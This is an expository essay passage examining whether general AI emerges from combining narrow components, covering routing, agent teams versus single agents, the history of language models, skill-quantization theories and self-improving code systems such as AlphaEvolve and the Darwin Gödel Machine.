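The system had few ways to detect a failure. If the router could not interpret a request, it was supposed to return an empty plan. A program can also detect a crash or a badly formatted result. But if the pose detector put an arm in the wrong place, the next model would draw the wrong pose without triggering an error. Detecting that mistake requires either another component that can evaluate the picture or several attempts to compare.

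### Choosing the chain

Suppose a system has 100 components and a task needs three of them in a certain order. If a component can appear more than once, there are 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 possible chains, and trying one per second would take more than 11 days. Many of these chains would not work because, for example, a program that processes pictures cannot use a sound file. But even if each component's output suits only 10 others, 100 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 chains remain. Beyond the abilities of its components, the combined system mainly needs a way to choose the right chain for each request. None of the components provides this, and each new component adds to the number of chains.

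*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tested how well a language model chooses from a library of skills, each a packaged way of doing one kind of job. The model's accuracy held steady up to a certain library size and then dropped sharply. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports this accuracy as 96% to 98% with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64, 78% with 128, and 64% with 256. At 78% accuracy, three independent choices would all be right only 47% of the time.

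The model mainly confused skills that resembled each other, so the size of the library was not the only cause. Choosing a broad category first and then a skill within it reduced the problem. This suggests that a large library can work if it is well organised.

### Errors between components

Even a correctly chosen chain of components can fail at the handoffs between them. If each handoff succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, a chain with ten handoffs succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and one with 50 succeeds about 8% of the time.

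Checking each step can make a chain of components much more reliable. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds 95% of the time, and the system makes three attempts and keeps any answer that at least two of them agree on. If the attempts fail independently, the step succeeds about 99.3% of the time, and ten steps in a row succeed about 93% of the time. But voting does not help if all three attempts make the same mistake.

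*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into single steps. Without checking, a step that worked 99.999% of the time would still fail about ten times in a million. Long chains of steps are therefore possible, at least for tasks that can be split this cleanly.

Splitting a task among components can also make each step more reliable. In the paper's model, a language model is more likely to fail at a step when it must attend to more text. A fresh component starts with a short note instead of the whole history, but each handoff adds overhead. Splitting helps when the errors avoided over the whole run outweigh that overhead.

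### Minsky, Drexler, Hanson and Yudkowsky

The idea that a mind is a collection of parts is much older than language models. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed that intelligence comes from many small processes, none of them intelligent. In his example of a child building a tower of blocks, a process called Builder turns on other processes that start the tower, add blocks and determine when to stop. The process that adds blocks turns on others that find, grasp and place them. Builder only turns other processes on and off, even though it seems to know how to build.

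Minsky thought that the power of intelligence came from this diversity and not from any single perfect principle, but he did not think that collecting processes was enough. His "Papert's principle", named after his colleague Seymour Papert, holds that some of the most important steps in mental growth are new ways of managing what one already knows. A child who learns to manage old skills better can do more without gaining any new skill. On this view, much of the progress toward generality comes from improving the equivalent of the router.

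K. Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to whole industries in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, companies develop many AI services, each with a bounded task, and together the services can do what people expect of a superintelligent machine. AI also helps develop new services as new needs arise. But a system with a bounded task can still be broad in other ways. A translation service, for example, needs broad knowledge of the world to translate well. Drexler's model is therefore a weaker version of the accumulation claim than one that starts from spell checkers.

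In a 2008 debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson held that "intelligence" is a name for the combined effect of a great many tools, so he expected AI to advance through many modest improvements by many groups. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into how to build a mind to matter far more. He pointed out that humans can do far more than chimpanzees, even though the two species' brains have much the same design and evolution had little time to add many separate tools after their lines split. Hanson attributed much of that difference to culture, which lets people collect and share tools that no individual could invent.

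They disagreed again in 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Yudkowsky saw it as a simple, general method that outperformed decades of accumulated Go knowledge. Hanson replied that success at one game is little evidence of how many tools a broad range of tasks requires.

In language models, a single training method produced abilities that engineers had previously built separately, which favours Yudkowsky's view. But the method needed a vast amount of text written by millions of people, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content. Neither point supports the idea that joining finished narrow programs together will produce generality.

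### Alexa's skills

Amazon's Alexa comes close to a natural experiment on this question. In 2015 Amazon began letting outside developers add "skills", small programs for jobs such as ordering a taxi or running a quiz. By 2019 there were more than 100,000. Each skill's developer listed the kinds of request it could handle and some ways of phrasing them. Users typically had to ask for a skill by name.

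Alexa gained a very wide range of functions this way but did not become general. It could not work out that an unfamiliar request needed parts of three skills and then combine them. In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a version rebuilt around language models. Amazon said these models could act through tens of thousands of services and devices.

The history of Alexa is good evidence that the number of components is not enough by itself. It is weaker evidence against accumulation in general, because there are other reasons why the skills might not have added up:

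- Users did much of the routing, and they could not ask for a skill they had forgotten or never heard of.
- Many skills did nearly the same thing, so 100,000 skills were far fewer than 100,000 abilities.
- Developers built their skills to work alone, and one skill generally could not use another's results.
- Most developers had little prospect of earning money from a skill, so they had little reason to improve it.

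A defender of accumulation could therefore argue that Alexa had poor components and hardly any router. Alexa+ does not settle the matter either, because Amazon changed the router and the language models also brought abilities of their own, such as answering questions and writing text. Any improvement could come from either source.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, revive the accumulation claim with much more capable components. These are agents, programs built around a language model that can take actions such as searching the web or running code. Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not general individually. They expect economic incentives to favor such networks, because the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks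 and businesses therefore have reason to buy cheaper specialists and a system that directs work to them.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a group of agents can do financial analysis although none of its members can. In their main example, Agent A receives a request for a financial report and asks Agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, Agent D runs code to analyse trends, and Agent A combines the results into a summary.

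The agents in this example need each other partly because each was given different tools. If Agent A could also search, read filings and run code, it might write the report alone. Agent A also does the most general part of the work, working out what a financial report requires and making sense of the pieces. The example shows that a group of agents can do more than any one of them, but it doesn't show that a general system can be built from agents that all lack general ability.

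A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest signs to look for. Their basic test is whether a network routinely solves tasks that no single agent in it can solve, across enough areas to count as general intelligence. Observers could also track the most complex tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability, and whether agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. The last sign is easy to measure but ambiguous, because payment systems also contain such clusters.

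The change could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if someone introduces a much better router. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, offers a mathematical model in which agents develop roles without anyone assigning them. Pairs of agents play a game in which each chooses to go or defer:

| Choices | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Both go | −1 each |
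| Both defer | 3 each |
| One goes, one defers | 6 for the one that goes, 2 for the other |

If the agents reliably take opposite roles, they earn 4 each on average, compared with 2.5 if each randomises in the way that suits it best. Agents can see part of the record of each other's past choices, and they use it to guess who will go. A small difference between two agents grows into lasting roles if it leads to behaviour that increases the difference, but fades if this feedback is too weak.

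When agents play many kinds of game, roles can appear one after another or all at once, depending on how strong the feedback is in each game. Puelma Touzel proposes that platform operators look for early signs in the agents' records. The model provides a possible mechanism for cooperation to start suddenly. But its agents only choose between going and deferring, so it doesn't show whether their roles would together produce general ability.

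### Teams compared with single agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether teams of agents do better than a single agent. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, task set and design, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget. They tried four team designs: agents that worked separately, agents that reported to an orchestrator (an agent that divides up the work and checks it), agents that debated, and a mixture of the last two.

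| Tasks | Single agent's success (%) | Worst to best team, relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8 | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −70% to −39% |

Across all tasks and designs, the average change was −0.3%. The large gains in finance support Tomašev and colleagues' choice of example. Financial work divides well because one agent can study regulatory news while others read company filings or assess operations. In Minecraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. A single agent crafted a wall in three turns by finding the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the recipe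 took no time to look up and every agent could already see the inventory.

Teams that checked answers through an orchestrator or debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while teams that just joined separate answers together made 4.6% more. But teams with an orchestrator took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Teams also tended not to outperform a single agent that already succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks.

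These patterns may not hold everywhere. Two of the task sets had only 20 tasks each, and the newest models date from 2025. An earlier version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* used four task sets, and its abstract reports a formula that explained about 51% of the variation in performance. With six task sets, the figure fell to 37%.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect losses when one agent passes a summary to another. The summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it came from, so an ideal single agent with the whole text should do at least as well as an agent with only the summary. Real models use long texts imperfectly, though, so a good summary can still help.

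Tran and Kiela compared single-agent and multi-agent systems on questions that require linking several facts, with equal limits on how much text the systems could generate while reasoning. A single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every limit except the smallest, which was too small for either kind of system to reason usefully.

Many earlier studies compared a team with a single answer from one model, which gave the team more computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and separated the effect of teamwork from that of extra computing. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the model could answer several times. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single models that could answer several times or had a matched budget.

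In one of the audited studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A majority vote on five agents' initial answers was right 74.7% of the time, but accuracy fell to 71.5% after the agents debated.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a simple model of how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose each round corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. A group that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 60% after one round, because it gains 15 points and loses 5. A group that starts at 90% falls to 84%, because it gains 3 and loses 9. In this model, discussion lowers accuracy only when the group starts above 75%. This may help explain why working in teams helps strong models less, though real agents do not change their answers at fixed rates.

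Communication can add information only if the agents have different evidence. Suppose three agents each hold a card randomly marked 0 or 1 and must work out whether the sum is odd. They need all three cards, because with any two, odd and even are still equally likely. If all the agents have the same text, they can use discussion to think longer, but a single agent can think longer too.

None of these comparisons used narrow components like a spell checker or an image detector. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the agents in a team differed only in their instructions and, in some tests, in which language model they used. *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) comes a little closer by comparing a team of specialist essay graders with a single generalist. The team was better at spotting very weak essays, while the generalist did as well or better on essays of average quality. The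 team needed four language model calls per essay instead of one.

### Components or router

HuggingGPT offers a more direct test, because Shen and colleagues kept the pool of components and changed the router. Human judges assessed the results on 130 requests:

| Router | Plans that passed (%) | Requests resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 13 billion weights | 51.04 | 6.92 |
| Vicuna, 13 billion weights | 79.41 | 15.64 |
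| GPT-3.5 | 91.22 | 63.08 |

With the same models available, the system resolved nine times as many requests when GPT-3.5 was the router as when Alpaca was. The router also wrote the final reply, so not all of this gain came from better routing. Still, such a large difference suggests that the components did not supply most of the system's generality. Even GPT-4 had trouble planning complex requests. On a separate set of 46, it planned 41% of the sequential requests and 58% of the branching ones correctly.

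GPT-3.5 worked only with text, so it needed the components to draw a picture or find a pose. They widened the range of tasks the system could do, while the router accounted for most of its ability to handle requests nobody had planned for. A better picture model would have improved the pictures but would not have helped the system understand an unusual request.

In Kim and colleagues' tests on web research, strong workers seemed to matter more than a strong orchestrator. Teams with strong workers and a weaker orchestrator did better than teams with the reverse, for all three companies' models. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers even beat a team in which every agent was strong, by 42% to 32%. But the weak orchestrator, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the workers were all broad language models, so the result shows only that a general router need not be the best model available,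 not that a narrow router would be enough.

Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that today's AI most lacks coordination. He regards language models as stores of patterns that need a further layer to select the relevant ones, check that an answer follows from the reasoning, remember commitments, and decide when to stop or refuse. Like Minsky, he gives the part that manages the others a large role in intelligence. But in his proposal that part manages language models, which acquired their breadth in training, before anyone joined them together.

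The accumulation claim would have much more support if a system with narrow components and a narrow router could handle a wide range of unforeseen tasks. Alexa before 2025 was perhaps the largest attempt at something similar, but its users did much of the routing. A spell checker, a speech recogniser and a search ranker behind a fixed menu can do three jobs, or a few more if someone connects them in advance. Replacing the menu with a language model would let people ask for things the designers never considered, but most of that generality would come from the model.

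## How language models grew from a component into general systems

The language model, which gives a modern router most of its breadth, began as one factor in the formula used by a spell checker or speech recogniser. It supplied only the probability that someone would write or say a certain string of words. Over the next few decades, researchers changed its design, size and training text but kept training it to predict words. This history is the main evidence for the descent claim.

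### Counting words

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used the probabilities of word pairs to generate imitation English. Speech researchers later put such probabilities to practical use. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) describes a standard method that Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer, speech recognition researchers at IBM, published in 1980.

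The method starts from trigrams, which are sequences of three words. To estimate how likely a word is, the program counts how often it followed the previous two words in the training text. However, most trigrams never occur in any one text. Bengio and colleagues used a vocabulary of 17,964 words for one test, which allows about 5.8 trillion trigrams, and their training text of 14 million words could contain at most 14 million of them. A plain count would give all the others a probability of zero. Jelinek and Mercer's program therefore mixes four estimates:

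p = s₃ × p(word given the last two words) + s₂ × p(word given the last word) + s₁ × p(word) + s₀/V

V is the number of words in the vocabulary. The shares s₀ to s₃ add up to 1 and depend on how often the program has seen the last two words. Suppose "purple cat is" never occurred in the training text, but "is" follows "cat" a tenth of the time and makes up a hundredth of all words. If s₃ is 0.1, s₂ is 0.6 and s₁ is 0.29, the first three terms are 0, 0.06 and 0.0029. The last term adds almost nothing, so the estimate is about 0.063.

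This works well enough to help a speech recogniser choose between words that sound alike. But the program ignores everything before the last two words, and nothing it learns about "cat" carries over to "dog".

### What next-word prediction requires

A good language model gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. For a text of T words, researchers measure this with the loss

L = −(1/T) × the sum of log p(each word given the words before it).

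Training lowers L. If the model gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the terms would be 1, 2 and 3 using base-2 logarithms, and L would be their average, 2 bits. Researchers often report the perplexity, 2^L, instead. Here it is 4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

The formula says nothing about spelling, facts or arithmetic, but each of them can lower the loss:

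| Text so far | Next | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| You spell "rhythm" R-H-Y-T-H- | M | Spelling |
| The capital of Australia is | Canberra | A fact |
| 2534 + 7261 = | 9795 | Arithmetic |

If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2 as the next word after "The capital of Australia is", its loss on that word is 2.3 bits. If it learns the fact and raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.15 bits. This calculation comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues' *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), which also points out that memorising the answers to addition problems is very inefficient when the numbers are large. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so a model can save a lot of space by learning how to add.

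A query corrector has a much narrower objective. If someone types "capitol of australia", it should return "capital of australia", which it can do perfectly without any information about which city that is. If someone types the sum, it should leave it unchanged. Knowledge of almost anything people write about can help predict the next word, but it is useful to a corrector only when it helps choose between spellings.

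But trigram models already had this broad objective. A trigram model completing the sum can use only "7261 =", so it cannot learn to add 2534, however much text it trains on. As in the bounded-adaptation argument, the objective favoured arithmetic, but the functions the model could learn did not include it. Researchers had to build models that could compute a wider range of functions.

### From counts to neural networks

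Bengio and colleagues replaced the counts with a neural network that works in three steps:

1. It looks up a list of numbers, such as 30 or 100 of them, for each of the preceding words.
2. It joins these lists and passes them through a layer of units.
3. It turns the results into a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

Training adjusts the lists and the rest of the network together. Words that play similar roles tend to get similar lists, so training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" also makes "A dog was running in a room" more probable.

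The researchers tested the network on the Brown corpus, a collection of about 1.2 million words of varied English. The network, averaged with a trigram model, had a perplexity of 252, compared with 312 for the best model based only on counts. On news text the gap was smaller, at 109 against 117. The network also made better use of context. When the researchers extended the context from two words to four, the perplexity of one version fell from 270 to 259, while that of a leading count-based model fell only from 323 to 321.

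The network was still a component, however. Bengio and colleagues suggested speeding it up in a speech recogniser by having it score only the words that were ambiguous from the sound. Training it for five passes through the news text took about three weeks on 40 processors.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 also predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Both are transformers, a type of network that Goertzel credits to Google Brain. When a transformer processes a token, it calculates how much to draw on each earlier token in the context, so it can use a name or number from hundreds of words back.

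The table compares GPT-2 and GPT-3 with the models in Bengio and colleagues' news test. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) gives the training text and sizes for both, and LabIndex's *GPT-2* gives GPT-2's context length.

| Model | Training text | Context | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigram counts | 14 million words | 2 words | None (uses counts) |
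| Neural network, 2003 | 14 million words | 5 words | About 12 million |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 40 gigabytes | 1,024 tokens | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 570 gigabytes | 2,048 tokens | 175 billion |

The 2003 network had a new architecture and a slightly longer context than the trigram model, but it was trained on the same text. GPT-2 differed from the 2003 network in architecture, training text, context and size. GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 mainly in scale, because its architecture is almost the same, according to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

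OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), gives a reason to expect little from adding narrow tasks one at a time. Machine learning systems typically needed hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well. To generalise across tasks, a system might need as many tasks, because each one, with its own data and objective, counts as a single example. Developers would then have to build hundreds or thousands of datasets, which the paper describes as very difficult. Web text already contains many tasks, and a model can train on all of them with the single objective of predicting the next word.

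GPT-2 could do some of these tasks without training on a dataset made for them. On CoQA, a set of conversations in which people ask questions about a passage, it scored 55 on a measure of how closely answers match the correct ones. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* reports that GPT-2 matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using CoQA's 127,000-plus training examples.

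GPT-3 could also pick up a task from a few examples in its context. If someone typed three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, it could translate the fourth. Its weights stayed the same, so a single released model could do many jobs. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI trained eight versions with between 125 million and 175 billion weights, each on 300 billion tokens. Comparing them shows the effect of size with the amount of training text held constant. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reports that average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rose with size, and rose faster when the model had a few examples to follow.

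These results support descent, because a method that had been a component of speech recognisers now produced a system that could translate and answer questions. They only weakly support accumulation, because OpenAI did not build the system by joining finished narrow programs together.

### Collected text and usage data

GPT-2 and GPT-3 used a method that came from narrow systems, but the models themselves did not grow out of narrow products. Neither started from the weights of a spelling corrector or recogniser that had improved with use, and neither was trained mainly on a product's logs. GPT-2 was trained on WebText, which contains text from millions of web pages that people had written for other readers.

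Usage data played a small part. To find pages worth reading, OpenAI followed links from Reddit posts with at least three "karma", a score based on users' votes. This partly supports Kevin Kelly's suggestion that people train AI by adding links to the web, but here the links and votes only helped select the pages whose text the language model learned from.

Feedback from people using the products came later. GPT-4o could already do a wide range of tasks when OpenAI trained it on users' ratings in 2025, so that range did not come from the ratings.

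### General ability as many small skills

A defender of accumulation could reply that it happens inside the network. Michaud and colleagues propose a theory of how this could work, the quantization model. It assumes that predicting text depends on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.

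The theory also assumes that the usefulness of quanta follows a power law. The chance that a prediction needs the k-th most useful quantum is

p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive constant and dividing by ζ(α+1) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If α is 0.4, a network needs the tenth quantum about 25 times less often than the first, and the hundredth about 630 times less often.

Suppose a prediction has a loss of b if the network lacks the quantum it needs, and a smaller loss of a if the network has it. A network that has learned the first n quanta still has the higher loss on all predictions that need a later one. Adding up the probabilities of those later quanta gives an average loss of approximately

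L(n) = a + c × n^−α, where c = (b − a) / (α × ζ(α+1)).

Each new quantum therefore helps less than the one before. If every quantum uses the same number of weights, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the loss should fall with size at the same rate. For the language models that Michaud and colleagues studied, α was about 0.083. At that rate, doubling the number of quanta removes only about 6% of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss takes more than 4,000 times as many quanta.

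The amount of training text also limits how many quanta a network learns. Suppose a network needs τ examples that use a quantum to learn it. A text with D predictions contains about D × p(k) that need quantum k, so the last quantum the network learns is the one for which D × p(n) = τ. This makes n grow in proportion to D^(1/(α+1)). A rare skill could therefore appear suddenly, once D is large enough to include τ examples of it, even though the average loss falls smoothly.

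### Testing the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with 500 small tasks. Each task was to work out whether an odd number of 1s appeared in three particular places in a string of 0s and 1s. They made the task frequencies follow a power law, so some tasks came up much more often than others. As they increased the network's size or the amount of data, the average loss fell smoothly, but the network went from failing a given task to solving it quite abruptly. It learned the common tasks first, roughly as the theory predicts.

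This shows that the mechanism can work when the data fit the theory's assumptions. But the network did not have to work out which skill it needed, because every input contained a marker that identified the task. Ordinary text has no such markers, so a language model must also learn to recognise when a skill applies.

The researchers then studied Pythia, a family of language models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion weights, excluding token embeddings. The loss of the first six models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the curve. If the theory is right, a graph of how often each quantum is useful should have a slope of about −1.08 on logarithmic axes.

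To look for the quanta, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model had predicted correctly and confidently. They calculated how training on each token would change the weights, then grouped tokens that would cause similar changes. One group consisted of numbers that continued a sequence, such as a numbered list. The sizes of the groups gave a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

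The result is consistent with the theory but is a weak test of it, because any predicted slope between −1.04 and −1.44 would also have fallen within that margin. The researchers also found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes. This fits the theory if most predictions draw on several quanta, but it also fits a simpler theory in which learning is gradual. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

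A later paper, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), finds that the theory predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps. The paper offers an alternative, the Domino model, in which the time to learn the n-th skill can grow only in proportion to n.

Skills share weights in a real network, but *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests that the network still learns them in separate stages, because training changes the weights useful for common skills much faster than those useful for rare ones. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), a model can acquire an advanced skill only after learning all its prerequisites.

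Michaud and colleagues compare their theory to Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. If they are right, intelligence does accumulate from parts in some form, but the parts would be skills that one network learns together under one broad objective. That is very different from adding a ranker to a spelling corrector.

### When a narrow skill needs broad training

If skills build on each other, training only on the skill you want may fail. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested this with a harder version of the odd-or-even task. Each input had 64 places, each holding a 0 or a 1. Four easy tasks each depended on a different set of four places, and a difficult task depended on all 16 of those places.

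| Training data | Network | Networks that learned the difficult task |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult task only | Two hidden layers | 0 of 40 |
| All five tasks | Two hidden layers | 27 of 40 |
| All five tasks | One hidden layer | 19 of 40 |

The networks trained only on the difficult task failed even after 2 billion examples. Most of the successful two-layer networks needed fewer than 200 million examples, counting those from the easy tasks.

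The difficult task is hard to learn alone because partial knowledge does not help. A network that uses 15 of the 16 places correctly still does no better than chance, since the last place can always change the answer. The easy tasks provide intermediate steps, because a network can learn to solve all four in its first layer and then combine the answers in its second. However, some networks with only one hidden layer also succeeded, so this can't be the whole explanation.

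This is some of the clearest evidence for a modified accumulation claim, because learning the parts made it possible to learn the whole. But the whole task was still narrow, and the researchers describe it as fairly contrived. The "broad" training consisted of five closely related tasks. Some narrow skills may need broad training, but many clearly do not. The researchers point out that developers can train a self-driving car without a large collection of text, and Kuaishou's speller needed only queries and short texts.

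### How much transfers

The experiment also tests transfer cleanly, because the researchers could train one group of networks with the easy tasks and another without them. The evidence from large language models is harder to interpret. GPT-2 answered CoQA's questions without training on its examples, but it learned from web pages, which contain many passages followed by questions and answers. Some of its apparent transfer from general reading could therefore be practice at answering questions.

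GPT-3's results were also mixed, and broad training had not yet made specialised training unnecessary. GPT-3 beat the best specially trained models on some tasks, but not on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, or SQuAD2, which tests question answering.

In speech recognition, Whisper's mixed training and Gemini 3 Pro's transcription accuracy offer better evidence of transfer. But Google has not fully described Gemini's training data, so it is hard to know how much the model was trained on similar tasks.

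### From general models back to narrow ones

Developers now often make narrow systems from general ones. Google's Gboard proofreader and Gemini 3.5 Transcribe are two examples. Developers can also make rankers this way, by training a small model to reproduce a larger model's judgments of which pages suit a query.

Michaud and colleagues compared three ways of getting a small network for a narrow job: training one from scratch, pruning a general network by removing units, and distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the probabilities a larger one produces. As a simple case, they made networks that recognise only even handwritten digits, starting from a general digit recogniser with 2,400 hidden units. Only pruning consistently produced networks that reached 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden units.

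They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model from Meta, to predict only Python code. Removing units made its predictions much worse, but a little more training on Python recovered the lost performance. For a given size and amount of new training data, pruning gave substantially better predictions than distillation or training from scratch. The researchers call this finding tentative because they did not fully tune every method. Llama had also almost certainly been trained on a lot of Python already, so part of the pruned model's advantage came from that earlier training.

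The researchers could not find a separate "Python part" of the network. After enough further training, removing units at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. The odd-or-even experiment had a similar problem, where removing one skill sometimes left another partly intact. If large networks consist of many small skills, those skills are often tangled together, so engineers can't simply remove one.

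This reverse movement complicates the idea of a continuum from narrow to general. A spelling corrector from 2026 may be derived from a general model, so a system's narrowness does not show that it came before general systems.

### Does a very wide scope count as general?

Goertzel calls language models "closed-scope", however wide their scope, because he thinks they can do only some of the tasks that appear on the internet. Those tasks reflect what people knew when the developers gathered the text. People can go beyond existing knowledge, and over the past century they learned to do much of the work that the internet now describes.

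The quantization model makes this objection more precise. A network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it, so if a skill never appears in the training text, its frequency p(k) is zero and no increase in the amount of data D is enough. In that case, scaling up would teach the network more of the skills that appear in the text, but no others.

One reply is that a new task may not need a new skill. Someone can invent a secret code, explain its rules in the context and ask GPT-3's successors to use it, but the task only requires following rules and replacing letters, which are familiar skills. How general this makes a system depends on how many unfamiliar problems it can solve by combining such skills. Models from 2026 do far better on tests of these problems than the models Goertzel was writing about.

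Another reply is that language models no longer learn only from what people have written. Cursor's Composer, for example, also learns from whether its edits succeed with users. A model that tries many solutions and is rewarded for the good ones could learn something that was in no training document. This weakens Goertzel's description of the closed scope, though the model still needs someone to supply problems and a way to score the answers.

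Goertzel also argued that incrementally improving the language models of 2023 was not a practical route to human-level AGI with the computing power people could realistically obtain. He thought such models could form an important part of a broader system, which would make them components again.

Many researchers had similar doubts about scaling. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) describes a report on 17 topics in AI research that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) released in March of that year. In the report's survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

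The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were from academia and 19% from companies. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 53% were from North America. People at the companies building the largest models were probably a small share. They may know more about what those models can do, but also have a financial interest in optimism. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, and AAAI (2025) reports that only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). The 76% may therefore be a share of fewer than 475 people.

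The survey is good evidence that many researchers doubted scaling would be enough to reach AGI, but it does not show whether they were right. Later progress does not settle the question either, because developers scaled up the approaches of early 2025 while also making greater use of training by trial and error and giving models more tools. If a future system reaches AGI this way, the respondents could still have been right that scaling alone was not enough.

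## Software that does the operators' work

Every system described so far depended on operators to notice failures, choose data, set the objective, change the design, test the result and release it. If adaptive software is an early stage of general intelligence, software should gradually take over this work. It has begun to do so, starting with design.

In neural architecture search, which became popular in the late 2010s, a program proposes a network design, trains the network, measures its accuracy and uses the result to choose the next design. If a network has ten layers and each can be one of four types, there are 4^10, or about a million, possible designs, far more than an engineer could try by hand. But people define the four types, so the program cannot find a design that needs a fifth. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit in other automated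 methods for discovering algorithms, which need people to design a suitable search space.

### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, searches through programs instead of a fixed menu of parts. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs.
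2. AlphaEvolve takes programs from its database, and language models suggest changes to them.
3. The evaluator scores the new programs.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, and the cycle returns to step 2.

The 2025 survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses. Faster matrix multiplication speeds up the training of language models, including the kind AlphaEvolve relies on. Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to establish new results about how hard it is to find a nearly shortest route through a set of cities, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

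Writing a good evaluator can be the hardest part. Suppose engineers want a scheduler that fits computing jobs onto as few machines as possible. If the evaluator counts only machines, a program can score well by dropping half the jobs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Proving this is impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead. They began with one coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files.

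In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an earlier agent, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent examines the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code. Keeping weaker agents matters because a change that helps little at first may make a later one possible.

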